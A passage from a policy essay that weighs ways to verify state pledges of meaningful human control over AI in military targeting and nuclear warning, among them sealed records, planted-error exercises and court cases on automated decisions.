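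A state could cheat by keeping some drones or consoles off the register. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would add routine inspections and rely on national intelligence services to detect any secret program large enough to be a strategic threat. A smaller one might escape detection. Weapons that destroy themselves in the attack are also hard to check, because they can't be inspected afterward. Altmann would have such a weapon send its data to the control station just before impact.

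More troubling, a state could cheat without altering the record. It could assign a conscript to press the button whenever the software prompts it. The record would be authentic and would prove that a human took the step. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it's difficult to prove who gave a command, and propose physical keys that the operator and commander must guard, but a key can't show whether the person using it thought about the decision.

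They partly deal with this by setting a strict standard for the decision itself. The commander must have enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and must hold fire otherwise. Since the record contains whatever was on the screen, an investigator could see whether the operator had raw video or only a label reading "hostile", and how many seconds passed before the command. This would provide some evidence about judgment. However, the standard is so demanding that few modern militaries would accept it.

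The proposal applies to remotely operated weapons, so it wouldn't cover the piloted strike on building 37. But the same kind of record would work for targeting software, and could have settled the dispute over whether Israeli officers spent 20 seconds on each name in Gaza. At Minab, it could have shown who approved the school as a target and whether the database's warnings appeared on that person's screen. Under the Senate committee's draft, the Pentagon would keep the records of target selection, so a hash of them held by someone else would be a valuable and inexpensive addition.

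Hashed records suit nuclear warning centers less well than conventional forces. The centers have only alarms and exercises to record, and the details stay sensitive for decades. Each hash comes with a time, so a stolen database would reveal how often a center's systems raise an alarm, even if the hashes themselves were only "strings of gibberish", as Gubrud and Altmann say. The times reveal less in a conventional war, because the enemy usually knows when it came under attack. A government could hide how often alarms occur by sealing one record a day, whether or not anything had happened.

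### Exchanges between experts

NTI and its partners have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. NTI's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) summarizes an online meeting in May, the second of its kind, at which senior Americans and Pakistanis discussed how the principles of such reviews might apply to two very different systems. NTI says participants at a second workshop in China discussed new technologies and the American experience.

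These informal dialogues can help a government understand what another one means by "control" or NC3, and an inspection would be pointless without this understanding. They verify nothing, and the participants can't reveal secrets. Lin, who is very doubtful about agreements, supports such dialogues. They may also make official contacts, such as the planned US-China channel for AI incidents, more useful because the people on each end would know what to ask.

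### Exercises and planted errors

Under the Vienna Document, a set of European confidence-building rules, states let foreign officers watch large military exercises. Altmann would require something similar for uncrewed weapons. The closest nuclear precedent is from the turn of the year 2000, when the United States and Russia feared that computers would misread the new date. Russian officers sat with Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched shared missile warning data. The two governments then agreed to set up a permanent center in Moscow, but it never opened.

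Visitors would see that a human step exists and that people carry it out while being observed. To find out whether their judgment makes a difference, the organizers would have to plant errors. Airports do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags and counting how many the screeners catch. A warning center could feed false attack data into an exercise, and the benefit agency could add files with wrong payroll records to an officer's queue.

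Organizers can use planted errors, unlike approval rates, to distinguish careful officers from careless ones. If a team catches all 50 planted errors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show at that level that officers miss fewer than 1 error in 1,000, the organizers would need about 3,000 planted errors with no misses. An agency that handles claims could collect that many, but a nuclear command post would struggle to run a few dozen realistic exercises.

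People also behave differently when they know it's a drill, and a government could send its best crew. Shanahan calls exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no current simulation captures all of nuclear command in a real crisis. Deliberately introducing errors into a live warning system, as happened by accident with the 1979 training tape, would be more realistic but reckless.

### Civilian regulators and courts

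Civilian authorities have most of the means of checking compliance that a nuclear inspector lacks. The person affected usually knows about the decision and can complain. A regulator can demand documents and impose a fine, and a court can draw conclusions from a company's silence.

From December 2027, the EU AI Act will also require high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the organizations that use them will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months. For remote face recognition, the log must identify the people who verified each match. This is close to what Gubrud and Altmann proposed for drones, except that the Act does not require an outside party to hold a sealed copy of the log.

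Courts have already tested whether human involvement was real. In the Uber case, a district court accepted in March 2021 that employees had really investigated the drivers' suspected fraud. The appeal court rejected that account in April 2023, partly because Uber hadn't explained how qualified the employees were. In October 2023, a judge held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties for failing to give drivers the information the appeal court had ordered it to provide.

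The two courts disagreed about how much proof to expect from Uber. The appeal court put the burden of proof on the company, but no one can impose that burden on a nuclear-armed state.

Regulators have mostly enforced the right to reach a human. Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian business of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million in 2021 and €5 million in 2024. Both times it found, among other things, that riders had no adequate way to get a person to intervene in automated decisions about them. These cases concerned whether a human step existed, so the authority didn't need to measure anyone's judgment.

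The time a reviewer spends on each case gives some evidence of the review's quality. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was an ordinary way to speed up routine payments. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case proceed. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so figures like these can prove that no real review took place. A longer time doesn't prove that one did, since a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

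Even with these powers, civilian enforcement has been slow and rare. The Uber drivers waited two years for the appeal, and in Austria the dispute over job seekers' scores took more than three years to go from the regulator's ban to the highest administrative court. None of the European cases used planted errors, which would be the most direct test of whether reviewers make a difference.

| Method | A human step exists | Someone took it in a given case | The person's judgment made a difference |
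|---|---|---|---|
| Doctrine and national reports | Claimed, not proved | No | No |
| Fail-safe review | Yes, for those with access | Possibly, from past alarms | Possibly, if reviewers test staff |
| Audit by legislators | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Legal review of weapons | Yes, in the design | No | No |
| Sealed records | Yes | Yes | In part, from the data shown and the time taken |
| Expert exchanges | Only clarify what a state means | No | No |
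| Exercises with planted errors | Yes | Only in the exercise | Yes, on average |
| Civilian regulators and courts | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

### Lin's doubts and the replies

Lin concludes that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". He compares AI with the weapons that earlier treaties limited. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but they can't see AI development, which takes place indoors and mostly in civilian companies. Inspectors on site would do little better, he argues, because they would have to see the code that is actually running, and a determined government could easily disguise what that code does.

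Altmann agrees that no inspection can rule out a hidden autonomous mode, but replies that a treaty organization can investigate attacks instead of checking the code. This is a good answer for drones that fire many times in a war, but a poor one for nuclear weapons, because the pledge has already failed by the time there is an attack to investigate.

Lin is also thinking mainly of limits on AI capabilities, such as the ability to find submarines. A promise about people is somewhat easier to check. For example, the separate source of evidence in the redrafted Lima statement requires its own display or telephone line, and an invited visitor could see it and watch someone use it. The visitor couldn't be sure that officers rely on it on an ordinary night, or that there is no second room where software does everything.

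Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has compliance measures. This is encouraging, but states have less reason to break those bans than a pledge of human control over AI, because neither weapon would decide a war, while a few minutes of extra warning might save a country's missiles.

Perry World House is more hopeful than Lin about agreements. It thinks there may be more room for cooperation on the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons than on other parts of either field, and it notes that states have made modest progress outside traditional arms control. Its project to identify specific measures has only just begun.

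How much verification a pledge needs depends on what a state could gain by breaking it. Secretly keeping extra missiles would give a country an advantage over its rival, whereas secretly removing the officer who checks its warnings would save only a few minutes and raise the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake. Most governments should decide that the time saved does not justify the risk, so imperfect checks might be enough for them. A government that plans to launch before incoming warheads land would find the extra minutes more useful. Rivals would therefore have the most reason to demand proof from such a government, even though it would also be the most likely to have reason to refuse.
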